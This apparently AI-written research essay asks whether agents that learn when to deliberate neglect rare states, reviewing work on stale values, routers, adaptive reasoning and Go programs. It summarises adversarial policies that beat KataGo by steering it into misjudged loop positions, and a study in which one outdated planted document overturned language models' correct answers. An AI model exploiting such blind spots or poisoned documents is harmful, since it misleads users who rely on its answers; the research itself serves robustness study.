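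Designers can give an agent a measure of how familiar a state is. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) describes a confidence measure based partly on how close a new case is to the training data and whether the program handled similar training cases correctly. This measure was more reliable on unfamiliar inputs than existing methods that adjust a network's confidence after training. It should help with states that an agent has hardly ever visited. But a state that the agent used to visit often will still look familiar after the world changes, so measuring familiarity alone would not show that the state's value is outdated.

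### Confident and out of date

Language models provide a direct test of this last case, because they learn many facts well and stop learning when training ends. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six models 3,511 questions about who held positions such as head of government or team coach, and who owned particular companies. Some of the answers had changed since the models were trained.

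They measured how well different signals separated changed facts from unchanged ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Existing methods, based on the models' uncertainty or on signs that an answer was incorrect, scored between 0.49 and 0.57. The models were about as confident in outdated answers as in current ones.

Elbadry and colleagues then trained a probe, a simple program that reads a network's internal activity, on facts that had changed and facts that had not. It scored between 0.83 and 0.95 on facts it had not seen in training. They also asked pairs of models the same questions, with one model trained before a fact changed and the other after. The probe nearly always gave the older model the higher score for being out of date.

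The probe may be picking up clues that a fact was likely to change soon. It can't be detecting the change itself, which happened after the older model was trained. The ordinary uncertainty signals gave almost no warning of stale answers (the fourth premise), but a signal trained to detect them did. Elbadry and colleagues also used their signal to decide when a model should look up an answer. This took fewer lookups than methods that rely on the model's uncertainty, with comparable accuracy. But to train such a signal, someone has to supply examples of values that have already gone stale.

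A warning is also useful only if the agent then consults current information. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), twelve language models answered questions about facts that had changed. They were nearly perfect on long-settled changes, but most did significantly worse on recent ones. Some of the recent questions may have been harder. Giving a model one outdated document could overturn a correct answer, as it did for 74 of the 83 medical questions that GPT-5.5 had answered correctly on its own. An agent has the same problem if it deliberates using a world model that still contains the old locks.

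A learned confidence signal can also become outdated. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), reports that researchers have trained language models to predict whether their own answers are correct, but that this remains difficult on unfamiliar kinds of question. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) tested whether confidence estimates stay accurate as a model continues to learn. Training the estimator on several successive versions of a model helped, but left substantial room for improvement. An agent that learns how much to trust its values may therefore have to keep updating that confidence too, and it has few chances to do so in a state it rarely visits.

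## What happens in artificial agents that combine learned habits with search?

Artificial agents can also learn to switch between habit and planning. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) built an agent with three parts. A reactive network outputs an action as soon as it receives the current state. A planner searches ahead for a good sequence of actions, which takes time. A chooser learns from the results when to use each one.

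The reactive network performs well only in states like those it trained on. A chooser that saw the state would have the same problem, and Labiosa and Hanna give this as their reason for not showing it the state at all. While designing their agent, they ran into the problem that the argument's second premise describes, that deliberation estimates are poor in unfamiliar states. However, they didn't train a chooser that saw the state, so their experiment doesn't measure how much harm showing it the state would have done.

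### What the chooser sees

The chooser receives the reactive network's uncertainty, the agent's distance from its goal, and the chooser's last decision. It also receives the same information for its three previous decisions.

The uncertainty score comes from an ensemble. The reactive network is really four networks, which Labiosa and Hanna trained to copy the planner. When the agent picks from a list of moves, it averages the four networks' probabilities for each move j to get P̄(j), and calculates

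u(s) = −Σ P̄(j) × log P̄(j)

If all four networks assign probability 1 to the same move, the score is 0. If two assign probability 1 to one move and the other two to a different move, it is 0.69. For continuous actions, such as a robot arm's movements, the score is instead the variance among the networks' outputs.

Every move takes one unit of time, and planning k moves ahead takes another 0.5k. The agent then carries out the whole plan before choosing again. Ten planned moves take 15 units and ten reactive moves take 10, so planning saves time only if it avoids enough mistakes. The agent's return is the negative of its total time, so returns closer to zero are better.

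Labiosa and Hanna used five environments. In Box Push, the agent pushes three boxes onto targets in a small grid, and one wrong push can make the task impossible. In DoorKey, it picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. In Fetch, it steers a robot arm around obstacles. Maze is a grid of corridors, and in Navigation the agent moves freely around objects. The table shows average returns over 30 training runs, each tested on 300 episodes. The fixed strategies were to always react or to always make short, medium or long plans.

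| Environment | Chooser | Best fixed strategy | Chooser without uncertainty score | Chooser without history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push | −24.3 | −44.7 | −73.9 | −110.7 |
| DoorKey | −25.1 | −27.2 | −27.9 | −26.1 |
| Fetch | −12.2 | −30.0 | −16.1 | −21.1 |
| Maze | −19.3 | −24.5 | −25.0 | −19.1 |
| Navigation | −39.6 | −41.2 | −41.2 | −40.7 |
| Average | −24.1 | −33.5 | −36.8 | −43.5 |

The chooser beat every fixed strategy in all five environments. In Box Push and Maze, it picked the reactive network about half the time. Half of the tasks were familiar to that network, so Labiosa and Hanna suggest that the chooser had learned to tell familiar tasks from unfamiliar ones.

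### Why the uncertainty score mattered most in Box Push

Without the uncertainty score, the average return fell from −24.1 to −36.8. Box Push accounts for 78% of that fall, and the chooser did much worse there than if it had made a medium-length plan every time.

DoorKey, Maze and Navigation lost much less. Labiosa and Hanna think that in these environments the chooser used its recent history as a substitute for the score. If the last few observations show that the agent is getting no closer to the goal, the reactive network is probably failing. In Navigation, for example, the network sometimes got stuck on objects, and the chooser seemed to detect this and switch to planning. But this evidence arrives only after the agent has made several poor moves. That delay matters less in a maze, where the agent can turn around, than in Box Push, where it may already have ruined the task.

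The table suggests that the losses were also small because the full chooser had little advantage to lose in these three environments. In each, one fixed strategy did almost as well. Without the uncertainty score, the chooser did no better than that fixed strategy, so it had lost its whole advantage.

Removing the history did even more damage on average, again mainly because of Box Push. An agent that makes many decisions in a row can use its recent progress to judge whether its habits are working. The key-collecting agent makes only one decision in the rare room before leaving, so it has no recent progress there to use.

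### Unfamiliar to the network but not to the chooser

Labiosa and Hanna created 20 tasks for each environment and trained the reactive network on half of them. The chooser trained on all 20, including the 10 that were unfamiliar to the network, so it had plenty of opportunity to learn how much planning helps when the network is uncertain. The paper doesn't describe a separate set of test tasks, so the chooser was probably tested on the tasks it had trained on. The experiment shows that an agent can learn when not to rely on its habits if it gets a lot of practice, but it doesn't show what the agent would do in a state that is rare for both the network and the chooser.

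In a test closer to the argument, Labiosa and Hanna raised the share of familiar tasks. The chooser then relied more on the reactive network, and when all the tasks were familiar it never planned. This supports part of the third premise, because a learned chooser stopped deliberating when its habits always worked. Labiosa and Hanna didn't then give that chooser an unfamiliar task. The chooser would probably have received a higher uncertainty score than any it had seen in training, and it would never have learned that a high score was a reason to plan. With 20 tasks, the smallest share of unfamiliar ones they could have tested, above zero, was one in 20, which is still 50 times the visit frequency of the rare room.

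The chooser also relied less on planning when planning worked less well. When Labiosa and Hanna made actions slightly random, its use of the reactive network rose from about 45% to 70%, mostly because it chose fewer long plans. The agent carries out a plan without checking it partway through, so errors build up over a long one. When the researchers penalized planning more heavily, the chooser planned less often but kept roughly the same mix of short, medium and long plans.

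In Box Push, DoorKey and Maze, Labiosa and Hanna also let the reactive network keep learning from the planner's actions, so that the agent stored the results of its own planning. As the network improved, the uncertainty score fell and the chooser used the planner less, until it stopped using it. This is the best outcome in a world that doesn't change. They leave open whether the chooser could also track a decline in the network, for instance if it began to forget what it had learned.

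Forgetting might raise the uncertainty score, if the four networks forgot different things and began to disagree, but a change in the world would not. If somebody replaced the locks without changing how the rare room looks, all four networks would still choose the key, so the score would stay at 0 and the chooser would be no more likely to plan. Planning would reveal the mistake, because the planner in these experiments always had a perfect model of the environment.

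### A chooser that does see the state

A chooser can also work well when it sees the state. In *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026) gave their chooser the agent's state, a summary of the problem, and the planner's estimates of how good its current plan was. They trained it on 10,000 randomly generated problems and tested it on 1,000 new ones.

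In one kind of problem, a robot crosses an area with varying levels of radiation and absorbs radiation while it thinks as well as while it moves. In the example that Budd and colleagues show, the chooser planned briefly at the start and did most of its planning once the robot reached a safer spot. They compared methods by excess radiation, which is the amount the robot absorbed beyond what it would absorb on the best possible route if thinking added none. The excess was 2.4 times as high as the chooser's with the rule of Lin and colleagues, which is based only on the benefit of one more planning step. It was 2.9 times as high with a learned method that could plan only before the robot set off, from *Stop! Planner Time* (2024), an earlier paper by Budd and colleagues.

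The other kind of problem was a racetrack with two finish lines, where an obstacle might block the nearer one. It made sense to head for the nearer line with a simple plan and plan more carefully only if the obstacle was there. The new chooser again did best. The rule of Lin and colleagues had 37% more excess cost, and the earlier learned method had 30% more.

A chooser can therefore look at the state and still do well on problems it has never seen, as long as they resemble its training problems. But these results are averages. If one type of problem came up once in 1,000, the chooser would train on only about ten examples of it, and the 1,000 test problems would have a 37% chance of including none. Budd and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a representative set of training problems. They also assume that the planner has a perfect model. The planner starts afresh on every problem,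 so it has no old values that could be outdated.

### When search relies on stored values

An agent that relies on stored values beyond the end of its search, as in plan-until-habit, can repeat the mistake the search is supposed to correct, even if its model of the world is up to date.

Suppose that the key-collecting agent needs six moves to pick up the key, reach the chest and try the lock. Its model includes the new locks, but it searches only three moves ahead. The search ends with the agent holding the key, so it uses the stored value of holding a key, which is still 1. The agent therefore chooses to pick up the key, as it would have using the cached value alone. With a six-move search, it would have predicted that the chest stays shut.

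The agent then also learns, wrongly, that deliberating in the rare room is useless. Since the search recommended the same action as the cached value, the agent observes no gain from deliberating, and it becomes more confident in this conclusion each time it deliberates there. This connects the two failures more directly than rare visits do, because the stale value now corrupts the evidence the agent uses to estimate the benefit of deliberating.

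Shallow search can also hurt performance for simpler reasons. In Box Push, the agent that always made short plans had a return of −306.1, compared with −133.0 for the agent that never planned. Planning time explains only part of this difference. A planned move takes 1.5 units, so −306.1 corresponds to about 204 moves, still far more than the 133 made without planning. Labiosa and Hanna explain that short plans can't find the long sequences of pushes that the task requires.

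Programs that play board games rely on learned judgements throughout their search. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, uses a neural network with two outputs. One output, the policy, gives the probability that each move is the right one to play. The other, the value, estimates how likely the program is to win from a given position. The program builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. At each point in the tree, it follows the move with the highest

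Q(a) + P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Here P(a) is the policy's probability for move a, N is the number of search steps that have passed through the position, and n(a) is the number of those that tried a. Q(a) is the average value of the positions the search has found after a. The full rule also multiplies the second term by an adjustable factor. When the search reaches a new position, the program usually uses the network's estimate of its value instead of playing the game out to the end.

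The policy thus affects which moves the search considers, and the value affects how the program rates them. Suppose the program has a favorite move and one alternative, which it treats as worth 0.2 less until the search tries it. The search first tries the alternative after 17 steps if the policy gives it a probability of 10%, but only after about 42,000 steps if the policy gives it 0.1%. More search will eventually reach a neglected move, but the agent may have to search far longer than it normally would, and it still depends on the network to evaluate the resulting positions.

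### Loops on the Go board

The best-known demonstration of this weakness involves KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go much better than any human. KataGo learns by playing against itself, training its policy to predict which moves its search will choose and its value function to predict who will win. Its network therefore stores the results of many past searches. KataGo also has a perfect model of the rules, so any mistakes must come from what it has learned or from the limits of its search.

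Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed version of KataGo. Their first opponent tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game. After they changed KataGo to prevent this, a new opponent learned to lead it into forming a large loop of stones, then surround and capture the loop. *ResTNet* (2024) points out that human players recognise these loops easily, but that doing so requires a view of the whole board.

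The new opponent won all of its 1,048 games against the modified KataGo when KataGo didn't search. When KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, enough to play far better than the best humans, the opponent still won 95.7% of 1,052 games. Against the original KataGo, it won 97.3% of games at 4,096 steps, 82% at one million and 72% at ten million. Ten million steps can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The last two win rates come from 50 games each, so the true rate at ten million steps could be from about 58% to 84%. Increasing the search from 4,096 to ten million steps, about 2,400 times as many, raised KataGo's win rate from about 3% to 28%.

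Even amateurs could beat the opponent. It beat KataGo only by steering games into positions that KataGo misjudged. One member of the team, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server.

KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often didn't detect that it was losing until one move before the capture. These games show that an agent can search for a very long time, with a perfect model, and still not correct a confident mistake in its stored values. An agent that searched longer only when it was uncertain would have had little reason to do so here. However, the games don't test a deliberation estimate, because KataGo used a set number of steps for every move rather than choosing how long to search. They don't involve stale values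 either, because the rules of Go stayed the same and KataGo had probably never learned to judge large loops correctly.

They also show that a state can be rare in training but common once the agent is in use. In the earlier example, never deliberating was the best rule unless rethinking in the rare room could gain more than c/μ = 100. That threshold assumes the agent will keep visiting the room once in 1,000 decisions. If an opponent could bring the agent there on half of its decisions, the threshold would fall to 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. An agent that had sensibly learned to ignore the room would then be using the wrong rule.

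### What later defences achieved

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with these loops. That is one game in 1,250, about as often as the agent visits the rare room. This stopped the original opponent, which won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 version that used only 32 search steps a move. So with enough training overall, an agent can learn to handle a situation that makes up less than a thousandth of its experience. But after Wang and colleagues trained their opponent further against the improved KataGo, it used a slightly different loop to win 47% of games at 4,096 steps a move.

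Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on a later version of KataGo and tried two others. In one, they repeated a cycle nine times, training KataGo against the latest opponent and then training the opponent against the improved KataGo. In the other, they built a new program around a transformer, the type of network used in language models. KataGo's developer had suggested that its convolutional network, which combines information from neighboring points, learned to judge whether stones were safe by a local method that failed on large groups. A transformer can relate distant points directly, so it might have avoided the problem.

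Tseng and colleagues trained a new opponent against each defended program. All three opponents won by capturing loops.

| Defence | Search steps per move | New opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Training from loop positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The transformer's losses suggest that the convolutional network was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, because a program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so training gives it little incentive to explore the positions that would expose them. A very different or much larger network might still help. They note that *ResTNet*, which combines the two types of network, was more resistant to the loops than a similar convolutional network but remained vulnerable.

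The corrections KataGo learned over the nine rounds were narrow. Each new version soon learned to beat the previous opponent in more than 95% of games at 256 steps. The next opponent then changed the size or position of the loop, or the stones inside it, and usually began winning again. Human players find these variations about equally easy to handle. In the terms used earlier for shared parameters, k seems to have been low between positions that people would consider nearly identical, so correcting the value of one did little to correct the others. This is evidence against the idea that an agent will correct its values in rare states by learning from similar ones.

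Extra search worked better against some attacks than others. One new opponent won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096, even though it also used a loop. Another opponent exploited an unrelated weakness that led KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. It won 91% of games at 512 steps against a version from December 2023 but became less effective as KataGo searched more. *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of this work, reports that new attacks took more computation to find than attacks on an undefended KataGo.

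In all of these tests, the defended program's network stayed fixed while it played, so it did not learn from its losses. Tseng and colleagues suggest letting programs keep learning as opponents look for weaknesses. They found that training against a known attack took much less computation than discovering one. Over the nine rounds, training the opponents took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo against them.

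## Do language-model systems spend too little thought on rare hard questions?

KataGo searched for a set number of steps on every move. Many language-model systems instead reserve long reasoning for certain questions, because it is expensive and most questions don't need it. Some use a router, a program that reads each question and sends it to one of several models that differ in cost and ability. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) distinguishes this from cascading, where the system tries a cheap model first and moves to a stronger one if the answer looks poor. Other systems use a single model that learns when to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

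Both approaches are forms of learned metacontrol. The quick, low-compute answer corresponds to the cached value, and the router to the deliberation estimate. However, neither kind of system stores how good a goal is, and the answers to the test questions don't change. These studies can therefore show whether a system thinks too little, but not whether it fails to detect that a stored value is outdated.

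It also matters whether a question is hard, rare or unfamiliar. A question is hard if few models answer it correctly, rare if questions like it make up a small share of training, and unfamiliar if training contained nothing like it. A request to put twelve Welsh villages in alphabetical order may be rare but easy. A competition mathematics problem is hard, but a reasoning model may have trained on thousands like it.

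### Always choosing the smallest model

In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) trained routers to choose among four versions of Google's Gemma 4 model, with about 2, 4, 26 and 31 billion parameters. They gave 15,000 general instructions to all four models and used a copy of the 26-billion-parameter model to grade the responses. They labelled each instruction with the smallest model that did well enough, which was the smallest of the four for 79.3% of instructions and the largest for 4.2%.

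They trained three routers on 12,000 of these instructions and tested them on the other 3,000. The simplest used features such as length and punctuation, and the most elaborate was a small language model that read the text. All three chose the labelled model about 79.3% of the time, the same score as always choosing the smallest model, which is almost exactly what they did. Two never correctly chose a larger model, and the third identified only 3.6% of the instructions that needed the 26-billion-parameter model and none that needed the other two larger models.

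Garg and Sagtani count 621 errors in which a router chose too weak a model and only one in which it chose too strong a model. This imbalance adds nothing to the previous result. Larger models were the right choice for 621 of the 3,000 test instructions (20.7%), so a router that always chose the smallest model would make exactly 621 errors, all by choosing too weak a model.

Garg and Sagtani tested what the routers had learned by replacing the features with random numbers and, in a separate test, shuffling the labels so that they no longer matched the instructions. The routers scored 79.3% in both tests. They had learned how common each label was and almost nothing about which instructions needed which model, a failure called majority-class collapse.

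The smallest model is the right choice about 19 times as often as the largest (79.3 / 4.2), so a router that picks the most probable label will choose the largest only if an instruction's features are at least 19 times as common among instructions that need the largest model as among those the smallest can handle. Length and punctuation are far less informative than that. A router can behave this way without being overconfident. On average, the simplest router's confidence was within about one percentage point of its accuracy.

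This is good evidence for part of the third premise, that a decision-maker with little specific information falls back on whatever suits the common cases. Another version of the router helps separate the effects of rarity and difficulty. Garg and Sagtani trained it with equal weight on all four labels, which in effect made the rare labels common without making any instruction easier. It identified 54.8% of the instructions that needed the largest model, up from zero, so the label's rarity had hurt the original router's performance. But it chose the right model only 41.6% of the time overall, because it sent more than half of the simplest instructions to larger models than they needed. Its features carried little information, though Garg and Sagtani conclude that the task is learnable. It identified an average of 31% of the instructions under each label, and guessing would give 25%.

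The labels may also have trained the routers to send the hardest instructions to the smallest model. No model earned full marks on 13.4% of the instructions, yet every instruction received one of the four labels. The smallest model earned full marks on 66.4%. These add up to 79.8%, close to the 79.3% labelled for the smallest model, so the instructions on which no model earned full marks probably got that label too. This saves money, since a stronger model would also have failed, but the labels then don't distinguish instructions the smallest model can handle from those no model can.

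Garg and Sagtani also tried their router on medical exam questions. Its training had included none of these, so they were unfamiliar rather than rare. The router's accuracy was 39.2%, again close to that of always choosing the smallest model, which answered 42.9% of the questions correctly. The largest model answered 83.3% correctly, so more thought would have helped considerably. One question asked which supplement a five-day-old breastfed boy needed. The router sent it to the smallest model, which answered "rickets", the disease the supplement prevents. The two largest models answered correctly.

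The exact percentages may be inaccurate, partly because the model that marked the responses was also one of the four being compared. On a general-knowledge test with an answer key, it gave the largest model a score 24 points too low, and on the medical questions a score about 6 points too high. The training instructions had no answer key, so the number of wrong labels is unknown. All four models also came from one family and had their reasoning mode switched off. A different family might have produced less lopsided labels, and a router with better features might have collapsed less.

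### Hard questions with plenty of examples

If routers fail on hard questions because they have seen too few of them, more training data should help. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Routing Plateau* after comparing 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, with 9 to 112 models to choose from. They called a question hard if at most about 30% of the available models answered it correctly, or at most three in the smaller sets of models. They then compared each router with a perfect one, which picks a model that answers correctly whenever one exists.

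| Benchmark | Hard questions, as a share of all questions | Hard questions' share of the gap to a perfect router |
|---|---|---|
| CARROT/SPROUT | 8.5% | 53.3% |
| RouterBench | 13.2% | 64.1% |
| Nine-by-30k | 14.0% | 64.8% |
| R2-Bench | 16.0% | 68.0% |
| EmbedLLM | 43.2% | 80.7% |

On every benchmark except EmbedLLM, hard questions were a small minority but accounted for more than half of what the routers lost. Some of this follows from the definition of a hard question. If only three of nine models can answer a question, almost any method of choosing a model will pick a wrong one more often than if eight can.

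These losses don't come from thinking too little, if that means choosing weak models. The routers aimed only for accuracy and ignored price, so the safe choice was the model with the best overall record. They picked that model far more often than the others, and about as often on hard questions as on the rest, even though the ability to answer hard questions was spread more evenly across models. These routers fell back on the strongest model, whereas Garg and Sagtani's fell back on the weakest. Both sets of routers mostly learned what works on average, and the price of using the models determined whether they spent too little thought or too much.

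Lu and colleagues then increased the training set for eight of the routers from about 23,000 questions to 302,000, tripled the size of the network that reads the question, and let training adjust that network as well. Together these changes raised accuracy by 1.24 points on average, which left the routers 13.27 points below perfect. If 14% of the added questions were hard, the number of hard examples rose from about 3,200 to about 42,000. A shortage of hard examples therefore explains little of the gap, although some kinds of hard question may still have been rare.

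A simpler method did equally well. It looks up the most similar training questions and copies whichever model did best on them. With the larger dataset and reading network, but no further adjustment, it matched the average accuracy of the eight trained routers. Lu and colleagues suspect that the text of a question just doesn't reveal which model will get it right, and suggest letting the router see the beginning of a model's attempt. That would amount to deliberating a little before deciding whether to deliberate more. (Lucky answers don't explain the gap. When they took the majority result from ten attempts by each model, about 93% of it remained.)

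### When the hardest questions are not worth the money

Even a router that knew exactly how hard each question was could have good reason to neglect the hardest ones. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, show this with a standard formula from educational testing. A model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty d correctly with probability σ(θ − d), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). Using a strong model with ability θ₁ instead of a weak one with ability θ₂ therefore raises the chance of a correct answer by

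σ(θ₁ − d) − σ(θ₂ − d)

This gain is largest when d = (θ₁ + θ₂)/2, halfway between the two models' abilities. It shrinks towards zero for easier questions, which both models get right, and for harder ones, which both get wrong. Suppose the strong model's ability is 2 and the weak model's is 0.

| Question | Difficulty | Weak model correct | Strong model correct | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | −2 | 88% | 98% | 10 points |
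| Moderate | 1 | 27% | 73% | 46 points |
| Very hard | 4 | 2% | 12% | 10 points |

If the strong model's extra price is worth 20 points of accuracy, the rule D(s) > c selects the strong model only for the moderate question. Leaving the very hard question to the weak model is then correct and doesn't count as under-deliberation.

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They sent a fifth of their questions to an expensive model and the rest to a cheap one. Accuracy was 6.3 points higher when that fifth came from between the 60th and 80th percentiles of difficulty than when it was the hardest fifth. Harder questions also tend to have longer answers, which cost more to generate. Choosing the fifth with the shortest expected answers instead of the hardest fifth lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points and cost 1.5% as much. A router rewarded for accuracy per dollar can therefore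 learn to reserve the expensive model for questions with short answers.

They also examined six commercial routers in 14 settings. To measure whether a router responds to difficulty, they looked at pairs of questions that differed in difficulty and went to models of different strength. In the setting that tracked difficulty best, the harder question went to the stronger model in about 59% of these pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

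The formula doesn't fully justify how these routers behave. A router that had learned to use strong models for moderately hard questions should do better than a random choice between two suitable models at the same average cost, but none of the 14 settings did. Most did significantly worse, some by around ten points. Wang and colleagues attribute much of this to the choice of models, since many routers spread questions over models that are neither the cheapest nor the best at their price. They work for Fastino Labs, a company in the field, but their findings didn't promote a product of their own. The router they built for the paper responded to difficulty but didn't beat the random choice either.

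The paper's own router had little room to improve because the cheap model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was only 1.6 points less accurate than Claude Opus 5, at 4% of the price. On questions that at least half of the models failed, Opus led by 7.2 points, with a margin of error of 7.6. When a cheap model comes this close, a system loses hardly any accuracy by thinking too little.

All of this assumes that every correct answer is equally valuable. If a correct answer to the very hard question in the table were worth five times as much as the others, its gain would be equivalent to about 51 points, the largest of the three, and the router should use the strong model for it. Wang and colleagues go further and propose rewarding routers for sending hard questions to strong models even when no model can answer them, because they think users would want the better model to try. They acknowledge that readers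 may reject this judgement.

### Unfamiliar questions

Routers do worse on questions unlike any in their training, whether or not the questions are hard. When Wang and colleagues tested their router on the kinds of question it had trained on, it sent more hard questions to the strong model than random choice would. On new kinds of question, its advantage was mostly too small to distinguish from chance. Training it on ten times as much data didn't make it any better at judging how hard those new questions were.

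Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, explain how this can happen. Many routers represent a question as a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together, then choose whichever model worked for neighboring questions. Torti and colleagues removed one family of questions at a time from training, such as grade-school mathematics, and tested the router on that family. On average, 78% of a removed question's hundred nearest neighbors came from a single other family that resembled it in topic or format, but this was rarely the family whose results best predicted which model to use.

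With these misleading neighbors, the router scored 0.6615 on RouterBench, where the score is accuracy minus a penalty for cost. Always using the best single model scored 0.6618, so what the router had learned about familiar questions did not help it with unfamiliar ones.

The same copying rule recovered some of the loss, scoring 0.7007, when Torti and colleagues instead represented each question by the internal activity of a language model partway through processing it. This supports the second premise, that the estimate is unreliable in unfamiliar states. It doesn't test the third, because they don't report whether the original errors tended to favour weak models or strong ones.

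### Models that learn when to reason

Developers can train one model to choose between answering at once and reasoning first, instead of relying on a separate router. *Think Right* (2025), by Singh, Chen and colleagues, defines underthinking as stopping too early on a hard problem and so getting it wrong, and overthinking as continuing to reason about a simple problem after finding the answer.

Training can push such a model towards never reasoning at all. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation*, trace this to a common training method. The model attempts each question several times, and each attempt i receives a reward rᵢ. Training makes an attempt more or less likely to be repeated according to its advantage:

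advantage of attempt i = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

To save computation, developers often give a small bonus to correct answers that are short. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 with reasoning and 1.2 without, a wrong answer earns 0, and the model tries each way four times. On an easy question, all eight attempts succeed. The average reward is 1.1 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so each reasoned answer has an advantage of −1. On a hard question, all four answers with reasoning are correct, but only one without reasoning is, so each reasoned answer has an advantage of only about +0.7.

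So a bonus of 0.2 for skipping reasoning on the easy question discourages reasoning more than three avoided mistakes on the hard question encourage it. A smaller bonus wouldn't help, because the standard deviation on the easy question shrinks with it and the advantage stays at −1. If nine questions in ten are easy and the model can't yet tell which, it mostly learns not to reason. The key-collecting agent likewise learns from the common rooms that deliberating is useless.

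Xu and colleagues describe a second problem. The usual method averages the training signal over all the tokens (words or parts of words) in a response, and the choice to reason is a single token at the start. In a 10,000-token response, that token carries one fortieth of the weight it would have in a 250-token response. So when long reasoning succeeds, training does little to reinforce the choice to reason.

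Their remedy is to compute the advantage from correctness alone and then add a small bonus for short correct answers, so the model is never penalized for a long correct answer. They also give the opening choice extra weight. After training on mathematics, their larger model skipped reasoning on 78% of the problems in a fairly easy collection but on only about 10% to 13% of those from a difficult competition. It was at least as accurate as a model that always reasoned, so the collapse is not inevitable.

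### Outside mathematics

Most of these models learn from mathematics problems because a program can check the answers, so questions on other subjects show how the models handle unfamiliar material. Singh and colleagues compared their method, TRAAC, with an existing one, AdaptThink, which teaches a model when to reason. TRAAC estimates how hard each training problem is from how often the model solves it, and trims reasoning more on easy problems than on hard ones. The table shows the percentage of questions that two small models answered correctly.

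| Test | Qwen3-4B: original | AdaptThink | TRAAC | DeepSeek 7B: original | AdaptThink | TRAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | 27.6 | 36.6 | 45.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 38.6 |
| AMC (mathematics) | 68.2 | 72.8 | 79.5 | 74.2 | 75.7 | 77.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 45.2 | 44.0 | 47.2 | 43.6 | 19.3 | 47.3 |
| BBEH (mixed reasoning) | 18.3 | 7.9 | 20.6 | 10.6 | 6.2 | 11.6 |

AdaptThink improved both models' scores in mathematics and lowered them elsewhere. Difficulty can't explain this, because the original DeepSeek model scored lower on AIME than on the science questions, yet AdaptThink raised its AIME score and more than halved its science score. A more likely explanation is that the science questions were unfamiliar.

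The length of the models' answers doesn't support the conclusion that AdaptThink taught them to think too little outside mathematics. On BBEH, Qwen's accuracy fell by more than half, but its answers became only about 7% shorter. On a set of simple general questions, AdaptThink made Qwen think much too long. Its answers grew from about 1,200 tokens to 8,200, and its accuracy fell from 90% to 69%. When questions were unfamiliar, the model seems to have thought too little about some and too much about others.

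TRAAC also trained only on mathematics, and it improved both models on all four tests. Xu and colleagues had a similar result with a model that skipped reasoning on 31.3% of a set of graduate-level science questions. It answered 50.4% of the set correctly, compared with 47.5% for a model that always reasoned and 35.3% for one that never did. What a model learns about when to think can therefore carry over to new subjects. Neither study proves that better choices about when to reason caused the improvement, since the training may also have made the models better at reasoning. To find out, researchers would have to make the same trained model reason about every question and see whether it did better.

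Tan, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Zero-Step Thinking*, compared ways of deciding whether a model should reason about a question before it starts reasoning. On science questions, the DeepSeek 7B model got 47.5% right when it always reasoned and 19.2% when it never did. When they asked the model how confident it was and let it skip reasoning if it reported being nearly certain, it skipped 54.5% of the questions and its accuracy fell to 29.3%, a clear case of underthinking. The same rule lowered accuracy much less on grade-school mathematics, from 92.3% to 89.5%, even though the model skipped 72.9% of the questions.

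Signals from inside the network worked better. One method, based on how spread out the model's probabilities were for a trial answer, skipped reasoning on 26.8% of the science questions with no loss of accuracy. But Tan and colleagues chose the cut-off for each of these internal signals after seeing the results, which a deployed system couldn't do. Another method made the opposite error and never skipped reasoning. The science questions were harder than the grade-school problems and further from mathematics, so this comparison can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of unfamiliarity.

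In *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) consider it an open question how well earlier methods judge the need for reasoning outside mathematics, partly because of mixed results like these. In their method, the model attempts every training question equally often with and without reasoning, and training adjusts only the token that makes the choice. This avoids the one-sided feedback described earlier, because the model keeps learning how much reasoning helps, even on questions where it would normally skip it.

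Even if a model attempts every question equally often in training, a kind of question that makes up a thousandth of the training set supplies only a thousandth of the attempts from which the model learns when to reason. A direct test would train three copies of a model on the same kinds of question but vary how common one hard kind is, making it half of the training set for the first copy, a tenth for the second and a thousandth for the third. If the third copy skipped reasoning on that kind much more often than the first, rarity would be the cause, because the questions would be equally hard for all three. None of these studies of learned reasoning ran that experiment.

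## Can the failure keep a means in force after it stops serving its end?

In the rarely visited room, the key-collecting agent picks up a key whether or not the key opens anything. In that one room, its instrumental value for keys produces the same behavior as a terminal value would.

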